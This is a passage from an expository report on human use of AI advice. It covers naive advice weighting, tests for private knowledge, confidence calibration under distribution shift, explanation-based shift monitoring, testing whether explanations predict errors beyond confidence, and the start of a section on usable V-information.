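They also ran a simulation using 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area, in which a naive reader estimated each home's price and other features. With nothing shown, the loss was 1. Showing the same ten features for every home reduced it to 0.385, and choosing ten for each home reduced it to 0.160. Showing all 43 features apart from the price gave 0.236, so the reader did better with ten features chosen for each home than with all of them.

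These gains probably overstate what real advice would achieve. The algorithm chose the features that brought the reader's estimates closest to the truth, and the truth included the home's actual market value. A diagnostic system can't choose facts that way because it doesn't have the correct diagnosis. The simulation also had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether people are closer to the naive or the sophisticated kind.

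### How people combine advice with what they know

Experiments suggest that people often average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls this naive advice weighting.

Suppose a manager would forecast sales of 90 for a product and the algorithm, which is more accurate, forecasts 100. The manager has no private knowledge about this product and should say 100, but splitting the difference gives 95. For a second product, the forecasts start out the same, but the manager also knows about a promotion that the algorithm doesn't account for and that will add 30 sales. The right answer is the algorithm's 100 plus 30, or 130. The manager's own forecast is 90 plus 30, or 120, and splitting the difference with the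 algorithm's 100 gives 110. Splitting the difference therefore makes the manager follow the algorithm too little for the first product and too much for the second.

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Their habit of averaging raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people what features the algorithm uses but not how it uses them. This reduced the error by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private knowledge, which reduced the error by 34%.

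This is some of the best evidence that information about a model can add to its predictions, since people had the predictions anyway. But a fact about the model's inputs helped them, and they didn't need reasons for each prediction.

A company can also avoid the problem by changing what it asks people for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking for a full forecast with asking only for an adjustment based on private knowledge. In the sales example, the manager would report "+30" and the company would add it to the algorithm's 100. The company would not use the manager's own estimate of 90, which is a noisier estimate based on information the algorithm already uses. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment gives better predictions when people make random errors, and that the two methods are equally good when people are perfectly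 consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage shrinks when people judge the private knowledge itself inconsistently.

Telling people which inputs a model uses doesn't always help them use knowledge the model lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the consensus of five senior specialists.

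The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful knowledge that the AI lacked. A statistical formula that combined their judgments with the AI's would also have been more accurate than the AI alone. But showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average, although it moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the probabilities improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

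Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained the radiologists' answers. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Only the second mistake can make advice harmful, because counting the same evidence twice can push someone past the right answer. Someone who only gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction without going too far, so any change the advice makes to their decision is correct.

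The researchers had told all the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and had shown them 50 examples of its output. That should have helped them add the clinical history correctly. But they were reading the same X-ray as the AI, and couldn't learn from this information which features it had already counted. This may be why disclosing the inputs helped in the sales experiment but didn't prevent double counting here. An explanation that marked the parts of the image behind each probability might prevent it better, but the experiment didn't include one.

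### Testing for private knowledge

This matters only if people have information the model lacks. They can have it even if they are less accurate than the model, since a doctor can read a patient's record badly and still notice things that aren't in it.

Alur and colleagues published a test for this in 2023. It pairs patients whose records are the same or nearly the same, and compares the doctor's predictions with what happened. It then swaps the two predictions in each pair at random and repeats this many times. If the doctor used only the record, the swaps should make no difference on average. If the real predictions are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, the doctor must have used something besides the record.

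Suppose that in each of ten pairs, one patient turned out to be sick and the other healthy, and the doctor gave the sick patient the higher risk in nine. Someone with no private knowledge would do that well only about 1% of the time. Pairs that match only roughly are weaker evidence, because the doctor may be responding to differences in the record.

The test can miss the knowledge that an explanation would make useful. In the two-coin example, a person who sees one coin should always say 50%, so swapping their predictions changes nothing. They know one of the two results needed for the answer, but that knowledge won't affect their predictions until they see the other coin.

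In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University, where five advisors used an algorithm's alerts to help decide how to support 520 students. The researchers checked whether the advisors' actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. Five types of action passed, and the researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisors' actions were plausibly based on knowledge from outside that data. In their notes, the advisors mentioned things like money trouble and personal circumstances, which fits this estimate.

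The evidence is weaker for actions than for predictions because an action can change the outcome. If advisors sent students to tutoring at random and tutoring worked, the action would still be related to better grades. Schechtman and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, and prove that observational data alone can't determine whether someone has it.

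A later method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) tests where private knowledge is useful. It groups cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart, then checks whether people's predictions separate good outcomes from bad ones within each group. If they do, the developer can combine people's predictions with the model's for that group. Otherwise, there is no sign that people's judgment adds anything, and the developer could use the model's score alone.

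An explanation can help people add something the model lacks only if they have private knowledge. If they have none, it can still reveal an error or make the record easier to use. When people do have private knowledge, the hospital may be able to record it and give it to the model. The clinical history in the radiology experiment is an obvious candidate, although privacy rules and the need to review the text by hand make it hard to collect for training. Explanations that help people use their own knowledge are therefore most useful when that knowledge is hard to write down in advance, such as what a doctor notices in the room.

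## When confidence scores fail under distribution shift

Calibration is a property of past cases. A hospital may have checked that 60% of its patients who score 60% are sick, but that figure helps a second hospital only if a given score means the same risk there. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or calibrate a model and the cases it is now used on. After a shift, a doctor who follows the score as before can do worse than a doctor with no score. An explanation could be valuable if it revealed that the score no longer matched the risk.

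### What a warning is worth

Suppose the model from the treatment example moves to a new hospital. Again 40% of patients score 60%, but now only 20% of those patients are sick. Treating one of them is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2

on average, so the average payoff over all patients is −0.8 instead of 1.6. If the low-scoring patients are also below the one-third threshold, the doctor should treat nobody and get 0.

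The doctor doesn't know whether the shift has happened. If its probability is 10%, a score of 60% means a risk of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, so the doctor should still treat. The expected payoff is

0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 1.36.

A perfect warning would raise this to 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.44, so it is worth 0.08 per patient.

Real warnings make mistakes. If a warning appears in a fraction h of hospitals with the shift and a fraction f of hospitals without it, a doctor who stops treating whenever it appears gains

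0.08h − 1.44f.

False alarms matter a lot because most hospitals have no shift, and stopping treatment there loses 1.6 per patient. Even a warning that catches every shift isn't worth following if it also appears in more than one in 18 of the hospitals with no shift.

### Inputs, base rates and relations

| What changes | What stays the same | What repairs the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: how common each kind of record is | The risk for each record | New outcomes, or old outcomes reweighted to match the new patients |
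| Base rate: how many patients are sick | How records look among sick patients and among healthy ones | The same adjustment to the odds at every score |
| Relation: the risk for a given record | Sometimes the records themselves | New outcomes, though the corrected score may say little |

A shift in inputs does no harm if all patients with the same score have the same risk. Otherwise, it changes the mix of patients behind each score. In the earlier example, half of the patients who scored 60% had a 90% risk and half had a 30% risk. If nine in ten patients with that score at the new hospital have a 30% risk, the average risk falls to 36%. Recalibrating on new patients corrects the average but does not remove the grouping loss. No mix of the two groups can bring the average below 30%, so the 20% risk at the new hospital must have some other cause.

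A shift in base rates is the easiest to repair. In the odds rule, only the prior odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

If the share of patients who are sick falls from 30% to 1 in 15, the prior odds fall from 3/7 to 1/14, a factor of six. The odds for a patient who scores 60% then fall from 1.5 to 0.25, which is a 20% risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies the same correction when the outcome becomes more common and the old scores are too low. To make the correction, the hospital needs to know only its new base rate. It might also notice the shift without outcome data, because the share of patients scoring 60% would drop from 40% to about 27%.

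A change in the relation between record and outcome is more serious. Suppose the model reads X-rays, and the old hospital used a portable scanner mostly for its sicker patients. This scanner prints a mark in the corner of the image, and the model learned to give marked scans 60% and unmarked ones 10%. The new hospital also uses the portable scanner for 40% of its patients, but chooses them at random. Since 20% of all its patients are sick, the risk is 20% at both scores. Recalibration would replace both scores with 20%, so the doctor would treat nobody and the payoff would rise from −0.8 to 0. Getting back to 1.6 would take a different model that based its scores on the patient's lungs.

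Scores can also become unreliable when neither the patients nor the trained model has changed. A developer may calibrate a language model under one setting and run it under another, for example with numbers stored less precisely to save memory. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that the guarantee from calibration may then no longer hold.

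### How a saliency map could give the warning

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part affected the model's output. For the X-ray model, it would highlight the corner with the scanner mark. But the map would look the same at the old hospital, where the mark predicted disease and the score was calibrated. The map shows that the model relies on the mark, but whether that is a problem depends on how the hospital uses its scanners.

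The doctor therefore has to recognise the bright patch as a scanner mark and know that the new hospital doesn't reserve portable scans for sicker patients. The map and this local knowledge are complements, because a doctor who knows how the hospital assigns its scanners, but not that the model relies on the mark, has no reason to distrust the score. Together, the two facts could provide the whole 0.08. As with the patient ID numbers, a single check before installation would be enough.

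Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a close equivalent of the scanner mark in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a model to tell birds from dogs using pictures with every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo. The model was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. Most of the explanation methods they tried put weight on the background.

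The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether each was ready to sell. They saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map. Depending on the kind of map, the median rating was 4, 4 or 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Many participants noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place, but some still recommended the model. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Doctors usually can't judge a model this way, since they wouldn't need the AI if they could see at a glance that its diagnosis was wrong.

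The same study shows how hard it can be to spot an unsuitable model by eye. Using pictures of clothing, the researchers compared saliency maps from a model trained on clothing with maps from models trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. With a basic saliency method, the clothing and digit models' maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, where 1 means identical, but the two models' rankings of the pixels by importance had a correlation very close to zero. A computer comparing the rankings could detect a difference that a person looking at the maps might miss.

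### How badly calibration degrades

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided the standard early evidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They compared ways of producing confidence scores on images, text and advertising data, and made the test cases steadily less like the training cases, for instance by blurring photographs. Every method's scores got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data didn't usually carry over to the shifted data.

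One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data. On distorted photographs, the median gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.102 with no correction, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 with an average of ten separately trained models. On shifted advertising data, temperature scaling made the gap slightly larger than it was with no correction. Recalibrating on old data therefore protects poorly against shift, but averaging several models helps considerably.

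*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models trained on more data tended to be better calibrated under shift, but recent language models still have trouble. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that one such model was overconfident on unfamiliar data and that temperature scaling only partly corrected the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. The training also improved calibration on two sets of general questions, but errors remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a new method calibrated on some languages and tested on others had an average gap of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities.

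She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, found a more worrying failure on medical questions. They paired right answers from a language model with wrong ones and measured how often the model was more confident in the right one. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 78% on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 51% on specialist questions. Searching a medical library raised accuracy on the specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the confidence scores were no help in identifying which questions needed a search.

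Five corrections to the confidence scores didn't help. Those that only rescaled the scores couldn't have helped, because rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. The paper also reports that higher confidence sometimes went with wrong answers. This finding is less certain, because the paper's figures for the same confidence measure on the specialist questions range from 39% to 51%.

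Five much larger models gave mixed results, so size alone doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. The best of them, Qwen3.7-Plus, answered 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly, but the figure for its stated confidence fell from 87% on the licensing exam to 61% on those questions. For a model with four times as many parameters, the confidence figure was only 54% on the licensing exam and 41% on the specialist questions.

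### Detecting a shift from changes in explanations

A developer can monitor thousands of explanations for changes without having a person inspect each one. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute SHAP weights for old and new cases, then train a second model to tell the two sets apart. If the second model does no better than guessing, the original model is using its inputs much as before. If it succeeds, its coefficients show which features the original model now uses differently.

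In one test, the researchers introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two previously uncorrelated features. Checking each feature separately didn't detect the change, but the SHAP weights clearly shifted. In another test, they shifted a feature that was unrelated to the outcome. This caused a false alarm when they monitored the inputs, but not when they monitored the SHAP weights.

These weights contain no information beyond the inputs and the model, so a good enough monitor of the inputs could do the same job. An input monitor that looked at all the features together detected the new correlation. The practical advantage of SHAP weights is that they ignore changes the model doesn't respond to, but they can still give false alarms. In a third test, two features swapped ranges, which changed the weights but not the distribution of predictions. If the outcome was still the sum of the two features,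 as in the training data, the model was as accurate as before.

Mougan and colleagues also say that their method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the scanner example, the same share of scans has the mark and the model responds to it in the same way, so the weights have the same distribution as before. The monitor would detect no change, even though the payoff fell from 1.6 to −0.8. Methods that estimate accuracy without new outcomes have to assume that such cases don't occur. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), for example, assumes a particular form of shift.

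A useful warning also has to arrive before the harm. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, studied models that classify networks, such as groups of linked financial transactions. Some of these models could recognise a class from either of two patterns. As the first pattern faded, the model could use the second, so its predictions stayed correct, but the explanations changed straight away. In simulations of gradual change, a monitor that combined two measures of the explanations gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 time steps before the model's accuracy guarantee failed. It gave no advance warning of sudden changes.

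When the researchers added a gradual shift to real Bitcoin transactions, the main measure gave a median of 27 steps' warning. It raised no false alarms in 15 runs without a shift. But none of the monitors detected the only real harmful event in the data, the abrupt closure of an online drug market. In the simulations, the main measure also missed all 30 cases in which the networks only became denser, although the guarantee failed every time.

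### Whether people notice

Experiments give little sign that explanations help people notice distribution shift. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had 1,296 participants in each of three tasks judge both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases. In two tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and in the third they guessed professions from short biographies. In one of the defendant tasks, the AI's accuracy fell from 68.4% on familiar cases to 55.0% on unfamiliar ones.

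People assisted by the AI did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases, they still did worse in the biography task but roughly matched the AI in the defendant tasks, largely because the AI itself did much worse. They were less likely to agree with the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones, but this wasn't true for biographies. Participants who could change a case's details and watch the prediction respond tended to find the AI more useful, but they weren't more accurate. Since no group saw predictions without explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations made people more alert to the shift.

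People may rely on an AI more when they should rely on it less. In Chiang and Yin's 2021 study *You'd Better Stop!*, participants relied more on the model for unfamiliar cases because they thought they performed worse on them. That is reasonable only if the model performs better than they do on those cases.

### Other ways to get the warning

Checking a few new outcomes is often the best alternative. Suppose the hospital finds out which of its first 20 patients who score 60% are really sick. Without the shift it should expect about 12, and with it about four. The best rule is to stop treating if six or fewer are sick. This catches 91% of shifts and gives a false alarm in 0.6% of hospitals without one, so it is worth

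0.08 × 0.91 − 1.44 × 0.006 ≈ 0.064

for each later patient. That is four fifths of the value of a perfect warning, and nobody has to interpret an image or know how the model works. Outcomes also reveal changes in the relation between record and disease, which monitoring inputs or explanations can miss completely. The drawback is delay: some outcomes take years to appear, and the doctor may treat many patients wrongly in the meantime.

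Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag cases unlike the training data, work immediately. They would help if the new hospital's scans looked unusual, but not if only the meaning of the mark had changed. *FMMO* (2026) describes a detector that examined one feature at a time and missed a slight shift in age that raised a model's false positive rate. The paper's solution combines several monitors, including explanations. In Szandala and Raczkowski's simulations, a detector that only counted each node's links gave 8 steps of warning, compared with 3 for the main explanation measure, when both were set to avoid false alarms on a harmless change. The link-counting detector also detected the denser networks, but at its default setting it gave false alarms in 87% of the harmless cases.

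Explanations have two advantages over these alternatives. They can help a developer choose a repair. *DriftGuard* (2026), for example, uses changes in SHAP weights to find out what caused a supply-chain forecast to deteriorate. They can also reveal a weakness before any shift has occurred. A hospital that sees the model relying on a scanner mark can refuse to install it, whereas checking outcomes would mean waiting for the first patients.

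## Testing whether explanations predict errors beyond confidence

A saliency map that shows a model relying on a scanner mark casts doubt on all of the model's predictions. But a doctor deciding about one patient needs to know whether this particular prediction is more likely to be wrong than its score implies. If researchers have past predictions with known outcomes, they can test whether explanations contain that information, and they don't have to show the explanations to anyone.

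### The two-predictor test

1. Label each past prediction right or wrong.
2. On some of the cases, fit an error predictor that uses only the confidence score.
3. On the same cases, fit another that uses the score and features of the explanation, such as the weight on each symptom.
4. Compare the two on the remaining cases.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this kind of comparison to study what grammatical information language models' internal values contain. They explain why the combined predictor has to include the baseline, which here is the confidence score. An explanation could predict errors worse than the score does and still catch errors that the score misses, and comparing the explanation alone with the score alone would not show this.

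In the treatment example, the AI labels 400 patients "sick" with 60% confidence and 600 "healthy" with 90% confidence.

| Confidence in label | Explanation | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | "Mainly the blood test" | 150 | 50 |
| 60% | "Mainly the fever" | 90 | 110 |
| 90% | "No strong signs" | 540 | 60 |

The next table compares the two predictors on several measures.

| Measure | Score | Score and explanation | Gain |
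|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.035 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.464 | 0.445 | 0.019 |
| Accuracy after abstaining on 20% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 3.8 points |
| Payoff, needless treatment costs 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Payoff, needless treatment costs 15 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

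Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The fall in log loss estimates the conditional mutual information between the explanation and the errors, given the score. This estimate includes only the information that type of predictor can extract, so a simple formula may miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find.

Accuracy after abstaining is the share of correct predictions among those the AI keeps after referring the most doubtful ones to someone else. If the AI refers 200 patients, the explanation lets it pick the ones whose labels are least reliable, but if it refers 400, the explanation makes no difference because the AI keeps only the 90% group either way.

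The gain in AUROC is worth nothing at the original payoffs because it comes entirely from ranking the blood-test patients above the fever patients, and the doctor treats both. AUROC counts every pair of cases, including pairs for which the best action is the same.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictor's probabilities, not on their accuracy. If the combined predictor's probabilities were all 15 points too low, its AUROC would still be 0.745. But a doctor who believed them would see a 30% risk for the fever patients and stop treating them, which would reduce the payoff from 1.6 to 1.25.

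### How a gain can be exaggerated

An uncalibrated score makes an explanation look more useful than it is. Suppose the AI had reported 80% confidence for the 400 "sick" labels, of which 60% are right. If researchers compared the log loss of that raw score with the combined predictor's, they would find a gain of 0.061, more than three times the true figure. The excess comes from recalibrating the score, which doesn't require the explanation, so the test also includes a predictor fitted to the score alone.

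The baseline should also include anything else that is easy to measure, such as answer length. Long answers from language models are more often wrong, so a signal may predict errors only because it tracks length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) therefore computes a length-removed AUROC. Within each problem, it subtracts the average from both the score and the logarithm of the length. It then fits a line that predicts the score from the log length, and measures how well the part of the score the line doesn't predict ranks the answers.

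Some measures of confidence are stronger baselines than others, and the confidence that a language model states in words is a weak one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

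The probabilities a model gives to its own words, or tokens, make a better baseline, but averaging them loses information. A few very confident tokens can hide long stretches of low confidence (*Deep Think with Confidence*, 2025). *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used how uncertainty changes during the reasoning, and its AUROC was up to 59% higher than an average-confidence score's. An explanation that predicts errors better than average confidence does may therefore add nothing to the full sequence of token probabilities.

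Leakage occurs when a predictor is given information that it wouldn't have in actual use. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports two cases from earlier versions of the same research. In one, material from the same question appeared in both the training and the test data. In the other, the predictor was supposed to forecast whether an answer would be right, but for 56% of the answers in one set, the text it was given already stated the correct conclusion.

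### Feature weights and image explanations

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the size of an explanation signals an error. Their explanations are sets of pixels that guarantee an image classifier's prediction even if all the other pixels change slightly. An unreliable prediction should need more pixels. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the average explanation had 177 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong.

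They then collected 500 right and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and the same for traffic signs. They fitted a classifier to 700 cases from each set, using confidence and explanation size. On the other 300 cases, the classifiers distinguished right from wrong predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs. The paper reports no classifier fitted on confidence alone, so these figures don't show how much the explanations added.

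Real predictions are also much less evenly split between right and wrong. The digit network above was right 93.8% of the time. If a classifier correctly identified 82% of the network's right predictions and 82% of its wrong ones, fewer than a quarter of the predictions it flagged as wrong would be errors.

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, compared error predictors with and without explanations. They tested a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages on three unfamiliar kinds of questions. For each kind, they fitted the predictors on 500 labelled cases. The baseline used the model's probabilities, the lengths of the passage and answer, and counts of different types of word. The combined predictor added the LIME weights on each type of word, such as proper nouns in the question.

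The scores below measure average answer quality as the model answers more of the questions, starting with those it is most likely to get right.

| Questions | Model's own confidence | Baseline predictor | Baseline with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with a misleading sentence added | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| Trivia | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Questions needing several steps | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

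Explanations helped a lot with the misleading sentences, which resembled the question but contained a wrong answer, and only slightly elsewhere. On the misleading sentences, the model was more reliable when it put weight on the question's proper nouns. In a further test, on whether a sentence answers a question, the combined predictor raised the AUC from the model's own 41.2 to 82.6. Explanations accounted for less than one point of that gain, so comparing the combined predictor only with the model's own confidence would have greatly overstated their contribution.

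Looking at examples can suggest features to test, but it can't establish whether those features predict errors beyond confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared explanations of right and wrong predictions by a toxic-comment detector. When the model wrongly flagged a comment, the SHAP weights were occasionally concentrated on a single trigger word. But they were also concentrated on a few words when it correctly flagged an insult, so it isn't clear that this pattern would help find errors.

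### Written reasoning and internal values

Fedorova and colleagues' multicalibrated scores and Dey and colleagues' predictors, both described earlier, showed that a language model's reasoning and internal values can help predict its errors better than its confidence alone. How much they help depends heavily on the baseline.

In Kirin's later tests, a small language model answered synthetic logic questions, and a predictor used the model's internal values from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer.

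| Baseline | AUROC of baseline | With internal values | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, 599 questions | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| Token confidence, 1,164 harder questions | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Token confidence and facts about the question, same 1,164 | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

The facts about the question included its length and the number of steps in the proof. With these in the baseline, the gain shrank by about two thirds, and its 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Part of the drop may come from a change in how Kirin combined the signals. Still, much of the information in the internal values was probably about how hard the question was, which a developer could find out more easily.

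Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. When the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the internal values ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the written reasoning also contained this information. Both methods mostly seemed to detect answers that the model would settle on too early.

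A separate test used the reasoning up to the final answer line to decide which answers to withhold, then measured accuracy on the rest. When the model kept 70% of its answers, 92.6% of them were right with the internal values, compared with 88.4% with only length and token confidence. But when the model could answer each question four times and compare the results, the early signal added nothing measurable.

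Larger models show a similarly modest gain. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A predictor using internal values had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. One using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

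By contrast, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger lead over a weaker baseline. Its linear predictors on internal values beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning.

Written reasoning is not always informative. On medical and science questions, *CoRA* (2026) found that surface features of the language often had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.60. They did better in mathematics, reaching 0.741 for one model trained to align its reasoning with its confidence.

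Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used a much more detailed explanation, a map for each reasoning step of which internal features influenced one another and the output. They fitted an error predictor on properties of the map. On synthetic arithmetic, its AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative. On school mathematics problems, it was 0.702, compared with 0.626. They compared the predictor with each confidence measure separately, not with a predictor fitted on all of them together, so the gain beyond confidence may be smaller. Catching 95% of the wrong steps in school mathematics would also mean flagging 80% of the right ones.

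### The folding argument

If the combined predictor beats the baseline, its output is a better score of the kind described earlier, and doctors don't have to interpret the explanation. By the folding argument, a developer can fold into the score whatever a machine can learn about errors from an explanation, so the display needs only what requires human knowledge or judgment. Ye and Durrett's method works this way, replacing the model's own confidence with the error predictor's output.

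The argument assumes that machines can read explanations at least as well as people can. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) provides some support. The researchers trained models as simulated users on the same information that people would see, and compared the results with experiments on people.

| Task | Explanation | Machine without | Machine with | People without | People with |
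|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 89% | 100% | 71% | 82% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 60% | 100% | 49% | 69% |
| Say whether the training data had a fault | SHAP | 67% | 100% | 41% | 67% |

The machine figures are for the largest amount of data tested, but on the second task the machine reached 94.5% with LIME after 16 training examples, compared with 15 for the people. The tasks are about how a model behaves, not whether a particular prediction is right, so they show only that people can miss a lot of what an explanation contains.

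The two-predictor test can also miss value that depends on private knowledge. In the two-coin example, the model's coin doesn't predict the model's errors unless the other coin is known, so the test would find no gain, even though the explanation is worth ½ to the person who has seen the other coin. The folding argument leaves this kind of explanation in the display.

The argument is harder to make when there are no labelled outcomes, because nobody can fit the better score without them. Ye and Durrett needed 100 to 500 labelled cases, and if a model is wrong only 1% of the time, 500 cases contain about five errors. Fitting the score on labels from other data is unreliable. Ye and Durrett's predictor, fitted on the misleading sentences, scored 72.9 on trivia, while the model's own confidence scored 76.7. Zhao and colleagues' predictor fell to 0.570 on school mathematics when they trained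 it on synthetic arithmetic.

Explanations have an advantage when there are no labels, because a person can still see that a patient's ID number is a bad reason for a diagnosis. But nobody can then tell whether people are finding errors or doubting good predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes participants who had correctly predicted a model's next answer, then relied too much on a plausible detail in its explanation that didn't determine the answer. Having experts label a sample of cases would usually be better, because it would show whether the folded score or the explanations predict errors.

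An explanation can also be valuable because it overcomes distrust, even if it reveals nothing about errors. At the original payoffs, a doctor who ignores the score and treats nobody earns 0 instead of 1.6, so an explanation that persuaded this doctor to use the score would be worth 1.6. A record of how often past scores were right could also persuade the doctor, and it is better evidence, because an explanation can be just as persuasive when the prediction is wrong. If the doctor distrusts the score because the hospital's patients have changed, folding the explanation into a new score doesn't help, since that score also depends on past cases. An explanation that the doctor can check against the patient might help.

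Folding also works less well when the reader has to correct an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it, because a score of 45% doesn't show what went wrong. In principle, a machine could give an error probability for every step. But none of the individual predictors that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the step that ruined a solution better than a rule that guessed a late step using only the length of the reasoning.

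Zhao and colleagues traced one arithmetic mistake to its source. Their model had multiplied before finishing the addition inside a bracket, and the map pointed to an internal feature associated with multiplication. When they switched that feature off, the model got the right answer. They could not have chosen this repair from the error score alone, because they first had to recognise what the feature represented.

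## Usable information: why redundant explanations can help limited readers

According to standard information theory, a spy who intercepts an enemy's encrypted orders has all the information in them, because unlimited computing power would be enough to decrypt them. In practice, the spy learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the orders, even though decryption adds no facts about the enemy's plans. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a measure of information that depends on the reader.

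An explanation computed from a patient's record is redundant for an ideal reader, but it may help a doctor who can't work out what the record implies.

### Predictive V-information

Xu and colleagues describe a reader by a predictive family 𝒱, the set of rules the reader can use to turn an observation into probabilities. A rule f that receives the observation x gives each state s the probability f[x](s). With no observation, written ∅, it gives fixed probabilities. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss of any rule in the family:

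H_𝒱(s | x) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](s)].

Predictive V-information is the amount by which seeing x lowers this loss:

I_𝒱(x → s) = H_𝒱(s | ∅) − H_𝒱(s | x).

If the family contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear formulas with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information is the variance that a linear regression explains. The family must let the reader ignore the observation, so V-information is never negative.

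Suppose a record gives a patient's blood pressure in each arm, and all four combinations in the table are equally common. A difference between the two readings suggests a blocked artery.

| Left arm | Right arm | Risk of disease |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 10% |
| High | Normal | 50% |
| Normal | High | 50% |
| Normal | Normal | 10% |

With the original treatment payoffs, an ideal reader treats the patients whose arms differ, for an average payoff of 1.25.

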